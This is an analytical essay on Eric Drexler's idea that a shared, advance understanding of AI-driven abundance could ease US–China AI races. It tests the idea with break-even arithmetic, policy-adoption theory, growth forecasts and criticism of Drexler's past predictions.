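# Spreading shared understanding of abundant futures as a strategy for easing AI races

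## The proposal and the argument from large gains

An AI race is a competition between states or firms to build more powerful AI first, in which each fears the consequences of slowing down. The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed easing such races by changing what the competitors expect from them. He argues that advanced AI could multiply the world's productive capacity so many times over that every power would gain far more from sharing in the growth than from dominating the others. Leaders who understood this in advance, and knew that their rivals did too, would have reason to prefer cooperation.

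Drexler came to the subject from nanotechnology. According to the biographical page *Eric Drexler*, he introduced the concept of atomically precise manufacturing, in which arrays of nanoscale devices would build structures by guiding individual molecular reactions, and worked out its principles in a 1981 paper and a 1992 book, *Nanosystems*. That background helps explain why the numbers in his argument are so large, since he starts from what physics permits, while an economist would start from past growth.

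### The race between the United States and China

President Donald Trump has said that beating China matters most in the AI race (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). His government restricts the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, and in November 2026 it moved to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a reason that month, saying that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

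The same two governments also negotiate. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for serious incidents, though Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count. When Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. But he also said that this understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

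So the two powers have begun to cooperate against some shared hazards but have not addressed the race itself. Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the September summit, raised the question of whether leading technological powers can compete and cooperate without their rivalry turning into domination or permanent confrontation. Drexler's proposal is one answer to that question.

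Companies face a similar pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, among them Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means slowing frontier AI development so that safety research and institutions can keep up. Amodei has since argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. Pachocki has suggested that laboratories adopt common limits on measured capability, and that each promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a particular milestone. Kaplan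 (2026) discusses this method in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Pacing concerns how fast AI is developed, while Drexler is concerned with why governments race to develop it. The two ideas fit together reasonably well, because a government that sees the race as a fight over a fixed prize has little reason to keep a promise to slow down.

### What Drexler proposed, and when

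Drexler (2018) set out the idea in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at a London conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. He argued that because AI systems perform tasks, and research and development consists of tasks, AI will increasingly automate research, including research on AI. At some point, he said, this would put the world on the verge of an enormous expansion in productive capacity. Abundance here means an expansion of that capacity by a large factor, such as a thousandfold, within the time horizon of a present decision. The argument depends heavily on that time horizon, as the arithmetic below shows. Economies have grown by large factors before, but so slowly that no leader ever had to consider the whole expansion when choosing a policy.

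Drexler argues against the belief that rivals face a zero-sum situation, where one side's gain is another's loss. Dividing a fixed stock of resources is zero-sum, but if the stock grows, the situation can become positive-sum, meaning that all parties can gain. Economists call an outcome Pareto-preferred when at least one party is better off and none is worse off, so even a one-dollar gain for one person would qualify. Drexler uses the more demanding term Paretotopia for reachable futures that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present. In the talk, he gave a half-joking example, though he insisted that he was serious, in which the billionaires stay on top and build starships while the world's poor stay at the bottom and have only orbital spacecraft.

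He also thought that no government could plan around such prospects because they lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas a community considers reasonable to discuss at a given time. He suggested preparing the ground through track-two dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts and former officials of rival states, so that when events eventually discredited existing policies, better ones would be ready, "with everyone knowing that everyone else knows" that a change of direction would be good.

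Six years later, Drexler (2024) restated the resource argument with more care about its assumptions, in an article also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He published it in his newsletter *AI Prospects* in August 2024, and followed it in May 2025 with *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* and *Coercive Cooperation*. Two years and twenty-seven articles into the series, he brought its ideas together in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. There he makes a more modest claim than the tone of the 2018 talk would suggest, writing that abundance "can't eliminate competition" but can blunt the incentives for "existential gambles".

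All these versions depend on people understanding the prospect of abundance in advance. In his 2024 article, Drexler writes that this prospect can reshape incentives "provided that these prospects and their implications are understood in advance". In the introduction to *AI Prospects*, he writes that the options he describes could become real "if widely understood", and that without shared understanding states risk pursuing obsolete goals. Leaders choose based on the results they expect, so a gain that nobody expects cannot influence their choice. If governments discover the scale of the growth only once it is under way, they will already have built their arsenals and chosen their strategies for a world of scarcity. Drexler therefore hopes that an early belief in abundance will ease the race, since the abundance itself will arrive too late to do so.

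Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, reach a similar view about timing by a different argument. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, and could bring enough material abundance to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. Human deliberation would not speed up as much. They calculate that if history had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They think some measures, including agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before the acceleration begins. One step they recommend taking now is raising awareness, so that decision-makers need less time to catch up at crucial moments. They are less hopeful than Drexler that abundance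 will bring rivals together, and much of their paper concerns new dangers, such as races to grab resources in space.

### The arithmetic of sharing and grabbing

Drexler makes his argument with graphs, and a small example puts numbers on them. Two parties, A and B, start with half each of a total stock of resources equal to 1. The total grows by a factor *G*, and A ends up with a share *s* of it. Drexler measures the value of resources by their logarithm, so that equal ratios count as equal gains: going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. A's gain in utility is then

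ln(*sG* / 0.5) = ln *G* + ln 2*s*.

A's gain is the sum of ln *G*, which depends on how much the total grows, and ln 2*s*, which depends on A's share. With an even split, ln 2*s* is zero, so A gains ln *G*. If A takes nine-tenths, it gains a further ln 1.8, about 0.59, regardless of the total.

Now suppose that an attempt to take nine-tenths may fail, and that failure puts A back at its starting point, with a gain of zero. If the probability of failure is *p*, the attempt is worth exactly as much as a safe even split when

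(1 − *p*)(ln *G* + ln 1.8) = ln *G*,  so that  *p* = ln 1.8 / (ln *G* + ln 1.8).

At any higher chance of failure, A does better to share.

| Total after growth | A's gain, even split | A's gain with nine-tenths | B's gain with one-tenth | Chance of failure at which the grab breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 | 59% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.89 | 0.69 | 20% |
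| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 | 8% |

With no growth, a grab that leaves the grabber no worse off if it fails is always worth trying. With 50% growth, it is worth trying if the chance of success is better than about 41%, which an ambitious government might well believe it has. With thousandfold growth, the chance must be better than 92%. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that nobody can justifiably be that confident. The pace of algorithmic advances, the extent of secret programmes, the reliability of intelligence reports and the outcome of a conflict between AI systems are all deeply uncertain, and he expects them to stay so. His case rests mainly on the combination of a very high threshold and a very uncertain contest, and it is a good one given the assumptions.

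The first assumption to examine is the logarithm, which Drexler said in 2018 he was adopting "for illustrative purposes". If A valued resources in simple proportion to their quantity, the break-even chance of failure would fall only from 71% with 50% growth to 44% with thousandfold growth, and abundance would do little to discourage a grab. If A's appetite faded faster than the logarithm implies (say, with utility equal to minus one divided by holdings), the figure would fall from 47% to less than 0.05% over the same range of growth. The result depends on how quickly leaders, acting for states, lose interest in having more. A logarithm is a fair guess for a household, but a much less certain one for a state that converts resources into military strength.

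Drexler writes that the difference in perceived value between half and nine-tenths becomes relatively small as the total grows. If value is strictly logarithmic, the difference stays at 0.59 and shrinks only relative to the shared gain, from nearly one and a half times that gain with 50% growth to less than a tenth of it with thousandfold growth. Logarithmic value therefore discourages a leader from grabbing the larger share only because the attempt is risky. A leader who was certain of winning would still prefer nine-tenths to half, and just as strongly however large the total.

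Drexler acknowledges this in a footnote to the 2024 article. He compares a choice between $100,000 and $200,000 a year to spend with a choice between $100 million and $200 million. The two doublings are equal on a logarithmic scale, but he says most people would care far more about the first. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which a person views it. That seems right about personal consumption, though he offers it as an intuition, without data.

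How much A would lose in a failed grab also matters. Drexler mentions global destruction as a possible result of conflict. If failure left A with only a hundredth of its original holdings, the grab would break even at about a 10.5% chance of failure with 50% growth and about 5% with thousandfold growth. Most of the deterrence would then come from fear of ruin, and abundance would add fairly little. Abundance makes the most difference to leaders who think they can try for dominance and return to where they were if they fail.

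A harder problem is that large gains weaken B's reason to resist a grab by A. In his talk, Drexler pointed out that with thousandfold growth someone could take a very large share and everyone would still be far ahead. As the table shows, once the total has grown more than fivefold, B is better off with one-tenth of the new total than with half of the old one. If a failed fight merely restored the starting point, then with 50% growth B would rather fight at any odds, because it loses so much from A's grab. Under the same assumption, with thousandfold growth B gains 5.30 by giving in and 6.91 by successfully insisting on half, so on material grounds it should resist only if its chance of success is above 77%. If A knows this, it may expect B to give way, and the risk that was supposed to deter A gets smaller.

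Drexler would presumably answer that people resist unfair treatment even when resisting leaves them worse off, and he does argue that actions aimed at reasonably fair outcomes are more likely to win support and succeed. This answer is plausible, but it means that the danger in grabbing comes from pride, fear and a sense of fairness, which a model of resources does not include.

Finally, the example treats the even split as certain. If an offer to share had a one-in-five chance of collapsing, perhaps because B cheated, then with thousandfold growth the grab would break even at a 26% chance of failure instead of 8%. The choice depends on how much riskier grabbing is than sharing, and so on what A believes about B.

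### One large decision or many small ones

In the same footnote, Drexler writes that it is important to his argument that decision-makers face "what is in effect a single-step decision" about a large expansion, rather than a series of incremental ones. He repeats this condition in a footnote to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*.

The break-even chance of failure depends on how much of the expansion a leader counts as being at stake today, even though the total at the end is the same. A thousandfold expansion is the same as about seventeen successive expansions of 50%. A leader who looks only at the next of these has 0.41 to gain from sharing and a further 0.59 from grabbing, so the break-even chance is 59% every time and never falls to 8%. At 3.5% a year, the rate of global growth that Drexler cites as typical, a thousandfold expansion takes about two hundred years. A leader who considers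 one year at a time should prefer a costless gamble on dominance unless it is more than 94% likely to fail.

A far-sighted leader could treat the many small decisions as one large one, reasoning that a failed grab now would forfeit the later growth as well. The argument therefore again depends on leaders understanding the gains in advance. How far ahead they would need to look depends on the speed of the change. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade. If output kept pace, growing as much in ten years as it would in a hundred at 3.5% a year, it would multiply about thirty-one times. The break-even chance of failure would then be about 15% for a leader who looks ten years ahead and about 30% for one who looks only four years ahead, the length of an American presidential term. The argument still holds at those figures, but it is much weaker than with a thousandfold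 gain.

Decisions about the race have so far been small. In the autumn of 2026 American officials were deciding which chips China could buy under licence and how far to curtail its remote access to computing power. The two governments had extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027, and their presidents were due to meet again in December. Officials can revise any of these choices within months, and they do not see any of them as a choice between dominance and a thousandfold expansion. This seems a more serious problem for the proposal than the exact shape of the utility curve.

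### The limits that Drexler sets

Drexler acknowledges that rivals fight over more than resources. Even if competition for resources vanished, he writes, its effects would persist in religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear. He points to two features of wealth that would help his case: people can have their fill of some goods, and one person can use information without depriving another of it. But he also points to motives that abundance does not satisfy.

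Status is one of them. Rank is zero-sum, because only one country can be the richest or the most admired. Drexler suggests that a vast rise in living standards would soften the problem somewhat, since everyone could live well even if large differences in wealth persisted. In the example, though, if A cares only about the ratio of its holdings to B's, *G* drops out of the calculation, so growth of any size changes nothing. Drexler says more bluntly that the desire for power over others "remains problematic".

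Security is the largest gap in this argument, because a state may race without wanting anything its rival has. Drexler draws on the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to defend itself look threatening to another, which then arms in turn. "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security", he writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. His remedy is defensive stability, a condition in which each side can reliably defend itself and neither can attack successfully. He argues that advanced AI would help bring this about by making it possible to deploy defensive systems quickly and on a huge scale, and by supporting inspection arrangements that reveal specific facts while protecting other secrets. In the 2024 article he asserts that such stability is achievable even between powers with very unequal resources, but says that a full treatment is beyond the article's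 scope.

That is a lot to leave for later, because the reason Bessent gave for keeping the American lead was defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government with that security concern could accept every figure in the table above and still race.

The example also treats each state as a single person with a single stock of resources, so it does not address who within a country would receive the gains. In *how and why to read drexler on ai*, a sympathetic reader of Drexler counts the future of economic concentration among the important questions Drexler leaves underexplored.

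### The links of the chain

The arithmetic bears on one step only. It gives leaders who already expect abundance, and who trust their rivals to share it, a reason to choose sharing. For the proposal to ease an actual race, several other things have to happen as well, and they have to happen in series, so that a failure at any point can stop the whole. Five links that each held with a probability of four in five, independently of one another, would all hold only about one time in three. The links are these:

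1. The prospect is real. AI can in fact expand productive capacity by a large factor, and soon enough to matter to people now in office. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort supplied by AI would keep growing at least 25-fold a year once it matched the human effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. Research effort is not output, however, and others doubt that abundance on this scale is possible.
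2. The prospect becomes discussable. It enters the Overton window of the people who advise governments. One route runs through what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share a causal understanding of a problem and advise governments on it.
3. Leaders believe it. They come to expect abundance firmly enough to weigh it against the familiar reasons for seeking an advantage.
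4. Each side knows that the other believes it. Mutual knowledge, in which each party knows a fact but may not know that the others know it, would leave each side guessing about its rival. Drexler's phrase about everyone knowing that everyone else knows points towards common knowledge, in which each party knows the fact, knows that the others know it, knows that they know that, and so on without end. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*: it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary.
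5. Decisions follow. People with the authority to slow a programme or sign an agreement act on what they now believe, even where their security services, their parties or their voters want something else.

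## How the idea is meant to reach policymakers before the technology does

In 2018 Drexler thought that advisers would be embarrassed to raise the prospect of abundance, which would keep leaders from weighing it. Much of his strategic writing since then has been about having the idea ready in policy circles by the time events make officials want it.

### Plausible technologies in place of realistic ones

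In his 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler distinguished realistic future technologies, which physics and engineering permit, from credible ones, which people in policy circles accept may arrive. The problem, he said, was that these were "disjoint sets". The technologies he considered realistic sounded like science fiction to officials, who were planning for futures that left out what he expected advanced AI to do.

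Drexler's remedy was a third category, plausible technologies, which are unfamiliar but close enough to current trends that an official can reasonably discuss them as contingencies. He wanted to pick plausible technologies that bring the same kinds of opportunity and risk as the realistic ones, so that a policy designed for the plausible technologies would also suit the realistic ones. He gave several examples of such pairs.

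| What Drexler considers realistic | What he would discuss with officials |
|---|---|
| AI services at a superintelligent level | Extensive use of high-end AI |
| Production limited only by physics | Strong, scalable automation, which already worries people because of jobs |
| Energy on the scale of the solar system, 10²⁶ watts | Very cheap solar power, with some of it used to capture carbon |
| The material resources of the solar system | More efficient use of resources, so that they do not hold back growth in the near term |
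| Absolute defensive stability | Movement towards greater defensive stability |

He treated AI the same way. In another 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* at EA Global, he started from "relatively narrow technical tasks" in AI research that he thought everyone would agree machines could take over. From there he argued that AI development would speed up, without asking his listeners to believe in a single machine that rewrites itself.

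However, the substitution weakens the incentive to share. A supply of 10²⁶ watts is about a quarter of the Sun's output and roughly five trillion times what humanity uses. Solar panels on Earth cannot come near it. Even a thousandfold increase in energy use would take more than a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Production might grow much faster than energy use, but technologies chosen for their plausibility will mostly support plausible amounts of growth. The incentive to share is much weaker with 50% growth than with thousandfold growth. An official who accepts only the cheap-solar version has a reason to worry less about oil, but little reason to stop seeking dominance.

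Drexler claimed only that the plausible version, which shows that resources would not limit near-term growth, was enough to escape "some of the zero-sum mentality". This version is probably best seen as a way to get people working on agreements, with most of the persuasion coming from events.

### From unofficial talks to a late pivot

The work would begin among people already willing to take advanced AI seriously, such as Drexler's audience in London. They would learn the concerns of the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor in each group's own language, and look for policies all of them could accept. Experts from rival countries would then discuss the results in track-two dialogue and draft agreements. Officials would carry on as before but let their planners treat abundance as a contingency, telling them, as Drexler imagined it, that "if it happens,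 maybe we'll take your advice". Eventually reality would give existing policy "a hard shove". Governments that expected great abundance would, for instance, find it absurd to fight over resources in the South China Sea, and the draft agreements would already be available when they asked what to do instead.

Drexler detailed this plan in December 2024 in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation: Preparing to Pivot*. He accepts that governments will keep competing for now, since he considers proposals to reverse current trends unrealistic. He wants them to change course "late in the game, but before a crisis", and he recommends preparing along three parallel tracks. The first, technical and institutional, is to study how AI could help states deploy defences and verification systems quickly. The second, political and cultural, is to examine how governments' views of their own interests might shift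 as the risks and opportunities change. The third, which he calls multilateral bridge-building, is to spread understanding of win-win options among the analysts who shape strategic thinking in rival governments.

He also sketches a scenario in four stages:

1. Preparing the ground. Studies of AI-enabled defence draw on the history of US–Soviet arms control. Track-two dialogues find unexpected common ground, and detailed contingency plans spread inside institutions.
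2. Tipping point. Mounting uncertainty forces governments to reassess their strategies. The earlier dialogues provide a framework for negotiation, and security establishments take on the job of developing the new defensive systems.
3. Strategic transformation. Urgency overcomes bureaucratic routine. Verification allows the first confidence-building steps, and the new capacity to build things quickly lets the powers change their military postures together.
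4. A new equilibrium. The great powers remain autonomous and still have unresolved conflicts, but those conflicts no longer threaten anyone's existence.

Drexler's sketch gives the least detail about the tipping point. He writes that contingency plans "evolve into a new strategic consensus" but doesn't say who decides this or over whose opposition. The one mechanism he offers is that security establishments would gain an important new role from the change.

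In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he goes further and writes that "None of this requires a receptive political environment." He thinks it does require understanding among analysts and advisers. Because institutions are not monoliths, he argues, planners can develop options that their leaders need not endorse, and when the old consensus breaks down, those options will be available to people who never commissioned them. He thinks even continued military competition could help by putting pressure on an unwilling rival, which he calls coercive cooperation.

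### When governments take up prepared ideas

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives the best-known explanation of why a government adopts an idea after ignoring it for years. It drew on 247 interviews about health and transport policy with people in and around the US government. Kingdon concluded that problems, policies and politics run through government as three more or less independent streams. Officials notice problems through statistics, complaints and disasters. Specialists develop policies and keep revising them whether or not anyone has asked. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. When the three streams meet, a window opens, usually briefly, in which a new policy can pass. Kingdon called the people who wait for such moments with a proposal ready policy entrepreneurs, and found that they attach the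 proposal to whatever problem has come up.

Kingdon's account supports Drexler on the need to prepare. Nobody has time to invent a policy after a policy window opens, and specialists may need years to get used to an unfamiliar one. But in Kingdon's account, governments adopt a prepared idea only when the politics are favourable too. Drexler is right if he means that analysts can do their preparatory work in an unfavourable climate, but Kingdon's evidence is against him if he means that governments could also adopt the result in such a climate.

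The ideas officials will consider also depend on the problem that prompts them to act. After a serious AI-enabled cyberattack, they would be looking for a proposal about cyberattacks. Drexler's verified defensive systems might meet that need fairly well, but his idea of thousandfold growth would not.

Peter Haas gives advisers a larger role. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), he described epistemic communities as networks of experts who share values, an understanding of causes, standards for judging evidence and a practical aim. He argued that leaders turn to these networks when they can no longer tell what their own interests require, often after a shock. The experts' advice then helps define those interests. Their influence lasts if they get government posts, as ecologists did in several of the countries that cooperated to clean up the Mediterranean.

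On this view, a government adopts a prepared idea when it is uncertain, when the relevant experts agree, and when some of them are already close to power. This is much closer to Drexler's picture, since he too expects uncertainty to make governments open to new ideas and advisers to supply them. AI researchers have shown that they can get attention quickly when they agree. In May 2023, hundreds of them signed a statement, along with the heads of the leading companies, that AI posed a risk of extinction. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed steps towards global governance of AI. But the signatories were agreeing about a danger. Experts disagree about abundance, so Haas's theory gives much less reason to expect them to influence policy on it.

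In a footnote to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler recalls that a US National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the case for atomically precise fabrication in 2006. By his account, the committee endorsed the physical principles and called for a research programme, but political resistance was strong and people forgot the report. The committee was more guarded than this suggests, since it also wrote that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems. Either way, the episode fits Kingdon's account better than the claim that a receptive political climate is unnecessary.

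### Whether a late pivot leaves enough time

The pivot Drexler describes can come only once AI is good enough to help states design and deploy defences at great speed. It also has to come before one side believes it is about to win, because, as he notes in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, a rival might see that prospect as an existential threat and strike first. Growing AI capability leads to both situations, so the faster AI improves, the less time there is likely to be between them.

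Drexler suggests that changes in military posture might credibly take years, and realistically only months. Arms control has been slower. The United States and the Soviet Union took thirty months, from November 1969 to May 1972, to negotiate their first limits on strategic weapons. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions to come in quick succession once AI accelerates research. If technology advanced at ten times its usual pace, thirty months of talks would span twenty-five years' worth of progress, and negotiators would probably have spent most of their time on obsolete weapons.

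He answers that AI would also speed up the diplomacy. It could explore a vast range of options, search for weaknesses in a proposal, and help the parties understand terms too intricate for unaided negotiators. This is reasonable for drafting, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot always leave such challenges to future AI systems. Some of the delay in reaching an agreement also comes from persuading legislatures and letting in inspectors, and a better draft may do little to shorten it.

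Kingdon's windows present another difficulty, because he studied one government and the pivot needs at least two. If Washington and Beijing each have a single three-month window at a random time in the next two years, independently, the chance that the windows overlap is about 27%. A shock that hit both countries at once would bring the windows together, which may be why Drexler relies so heavily on events. But such a shock would probably be a crisis, and he wants the pivot to come before one.

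The speed of AI progress affects how much time governments have to change course and how much reason they have to do so. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, an essay from 2026, forecasts at least a handful more years of continuous, uneven improvement, with several changes of pace but no single sharp break. On that path, governments would have more time but might have less reason, since nothing would discredit their existing policies all at once.

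*Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 essay about a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a faster path. The scenario is set in the late 2020s, as the world approaches an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. The US government realises that it has no control over the situation while the race continues, and the plan centres on a joint regulatory regime with China. Much like Drexler's, this policy is prepared in advance and adopted late, but the government acts because it is losing control, not because the promise of abundance persuades it.

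Preparation is still a reasonable use of effort. Drexler points out that preparing for a slow transition covers most of the work needed for a fast one, and the work is small compared with what is at stake. But even a complete set of drafts could reach policymakers too late.

### What officials were discussing by 2026

Ideas that Drexler chose not to discuss in 2018 are now commonly discussed among people who work on AI. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, treats as familiar the claim that nanotechnology and Dyson swarms (vast numbers of solar collectors orbiting the Sun) would follow within a few years of automated AI research. It criticizes people for not thinking hard enough about what it takes to build such things.

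The US government has also started planning for AI far more capable than today's. The defence act for fiscal 2026 gave the secretary of defense until 1 April 2026 to establish a committee on advanced AI (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*). Lawmakers wanted senior Pentagon leaders to examine the military implications of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The committee's tasks, according to Lawfare, include forecasting AI development, assessing adversaries' progress, analysing threats and devising policies to reduce risk. In June 2026, an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed adding preparation for artificial general intelligence to the duties of the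 Pentagon's chief AI officer.

Drexler wrote in 2024 that contingency planning for transformative AI was "already on the table", and these measures support his claim, though they focus on rivals and threats. A Pentagon committee with such tasks might well read a paper about shared abundance, but the paper would have to be framed around risk reduction.

EconoTimes' *Fed Outlines Three Super Intelligence Scenarios for U.S. Jobs and Growth* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said in November 2026 that staff were modelling three outcomes for AI, ranging from shared productivity gains to disappointing returns on heavy investment. EconoTimes' *Warsh Says AI Could Lift U.S. Growth but Warns of Economic Risks* (2026) adds that the Fed had convened AI experts to study the economic effects. Haas would expect an uncertain institution to behave this way.

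The experts policymakers might consult disagree widely about how much AI will speed up economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think its capabilities have already begun to explode. Yet they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. They contrast this with the views of AI insiders such as Amodei, who has spoken of 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has spoken of 30% and beyond. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has spoken of economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy to 2030 in three scenarios.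 In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year.

The table below carries four of these rates forward for ten years and applies the earlier break-even calculation for a grab at nine-tenths.

| Forecast | Growth per year | Total after ten years | Chance of failure at which the grab breaks even |
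|---|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | 1.5–1.6 | 55–60% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15% | 4.0 | 30% |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 14 | 18% |
| Douglas | 100% | 1,024 | 8% |

Ten annual doublings are almost exactly Drexler's thousandfold expansion, so his figure now falls within public debate, though at its far end. Economists and central bankers, at least, discuss explosive growth seriously enough to publish arguments about it and model it. But people can discuss a prospect seriously without believing it, and a leader who accepted the economists' baseline would see little more reason to share than in a world without advanced AI.

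AI's economic effects have not yet put strong pressure on anyone either. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appeared small so far. It judged that the recent pickup in productivity probably had causes that predate generative AI. If AI's capabilities advance years before output rises, as Moll and Imas expect, governments will feel its military effects well before they see the abundance.

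### How readers have received the writing

Drexler wants his ideas to spread through networks of analysts, and he ends *Framework for a Hypercapable World* by asking readers to help "make R > 1". R is the reproduction number from epidemiology, so he is asking each reader to pass the ideas on to more than one other person. If only one reader in ten understood the argument well enough to pass it on correctly, each of them would have to reach more than ten new readers for it to keep spreading.

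*how and why to read drexler on ai*, written by an admirer who has followed Drexler's work for more than a decade, warns that his writing is abstract and dense, and that readers tend to glaze over or to mistake an argument for a simpler claim and dismiss that. The essay describes Drexler's approach as "strategic judo", since he tries to arrange matters so that powerful actors will pursue good outcomes for their own reasons. Its author once hoped that others would translate the ideas for new audiences, but now thinks that people have to work through them and partly reinvent them. This is slow work that a busy official's adviser is unlikely to do.

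*Framework for a Hypercapable World* drew harsher comments. Drexler says he had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, summarise the core of his series, then steered and edited the drafts. Some readers complained that the result read like machine-written text and that its large metaphors explained no mechanisms. One defender replied that it was untypical of Drexler's work and a poor place to start.

Drexler answers the general complaint by arguing that simplification does more harm than difficulty. Complex ideas that spread casually "almost always round to false", he writes, because they lose their qualifications and informed critics then rightly reject what is left. This argument has some merit if the audience is a few hundred specialists. *Book Review* (2019), a favourable review of his AI report from the same year, observed that the field as a whole had reached a point where respectability among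 academics meant somewhat less public awareness.

*AI 2027*, however, has reached the top of government with a very different style. The scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, tells the story of a US–China race month by month. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared its flourishes to a thriller's and noted that even Vice President JD Vance claimed to have read it. That does not show that it changed Vance's mind, but it did reach a policymaker, and Drexler's work mostly has not. Charbel Raphael, a co-founder of the AI safety training programme ML4Good, has argued that the current bottleneck is political will, not research. If so, more of the careful analysis that Drexler recommends would not address that bottleneck.

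Other critics doubt Drexler's judgement about the future. In a 1993 forecast archived by Elon University, he expected devices to reach molecular dimensions around 2015, so that a million 1993 supercomputers could fit in a pocket. A good smartphone in 2015 roughly matched one or two of them. *A double feature on the Extropians* introduces a retrospective on forecasts that he and six other technological optimists made in 1995. One critic, citing the results, says that Drexler came last, having predicted complete nanotechnological assemblers and uploaded minds by 2026, and asks why anyone should listen to his predictions now.

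Drexler's defenders reply that he has almost entirely stopped giving dates, and that readers can judge his arguments without deferring to him. They also point to successes, such as his 1986 forecast that a global hypertext system would exist within a decade. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* credits his 2019 report with expecting millions of AI systems instead of one huge one, but says it needs revising because he did not foresee foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers now use to build many applications. That omission is forgivable, since the report came out two months before GPT-2. A list of hits and misses is weak evidence unless someone compares it with what other forecasters expected at the time.

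*Futurism's Track Record* concludes that futurists have tended to be much better than elite opinion at judging what would become technically feasible, but too optimistic about when, and as poor as everyone else at foreseeing the long-term social consequences. This conclusion is based on its author's impressions from reading many old predictions, not on a systematic survey. Drexler's claim that physics permits enormous abundance is the kind futurists often get right, but his plan also depends on the timing and on how governments will behave once they expect abundance.

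## Why each side must know that the other side knows

If the leaders in Washington and Beijing each privately came to expect abundance, neither would yet have a good reason to slow down. A leader who holds back while the rival presses on could lose everything, so the choice depends on what the rival will do, which depends on what the rival expects. Drexler allows for this in *Coercive Cooperation*, where he writes that states making an informed, rational choice would cooperate if they also had "mutual confidence". He doesn't say how much confidence they would need, but his numbers make it possible to calculate.

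### Drexler's payoff matrix

In Drexler's matrix, each side either cooperates on defensive stability or tries to dominate. The table shows what one side receives in each case.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 95 | −100 |
| Seek dominance | 100 | ±100? |

Winning outright is worth only 5 points more than sharing because, much as in the logarithmic example, someone who already has plenty gains little by taking the rest. Drexler concedes in a footnote that this small difference may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". He writes ±100 with a question mark because neither side can tell how an open contest would end.

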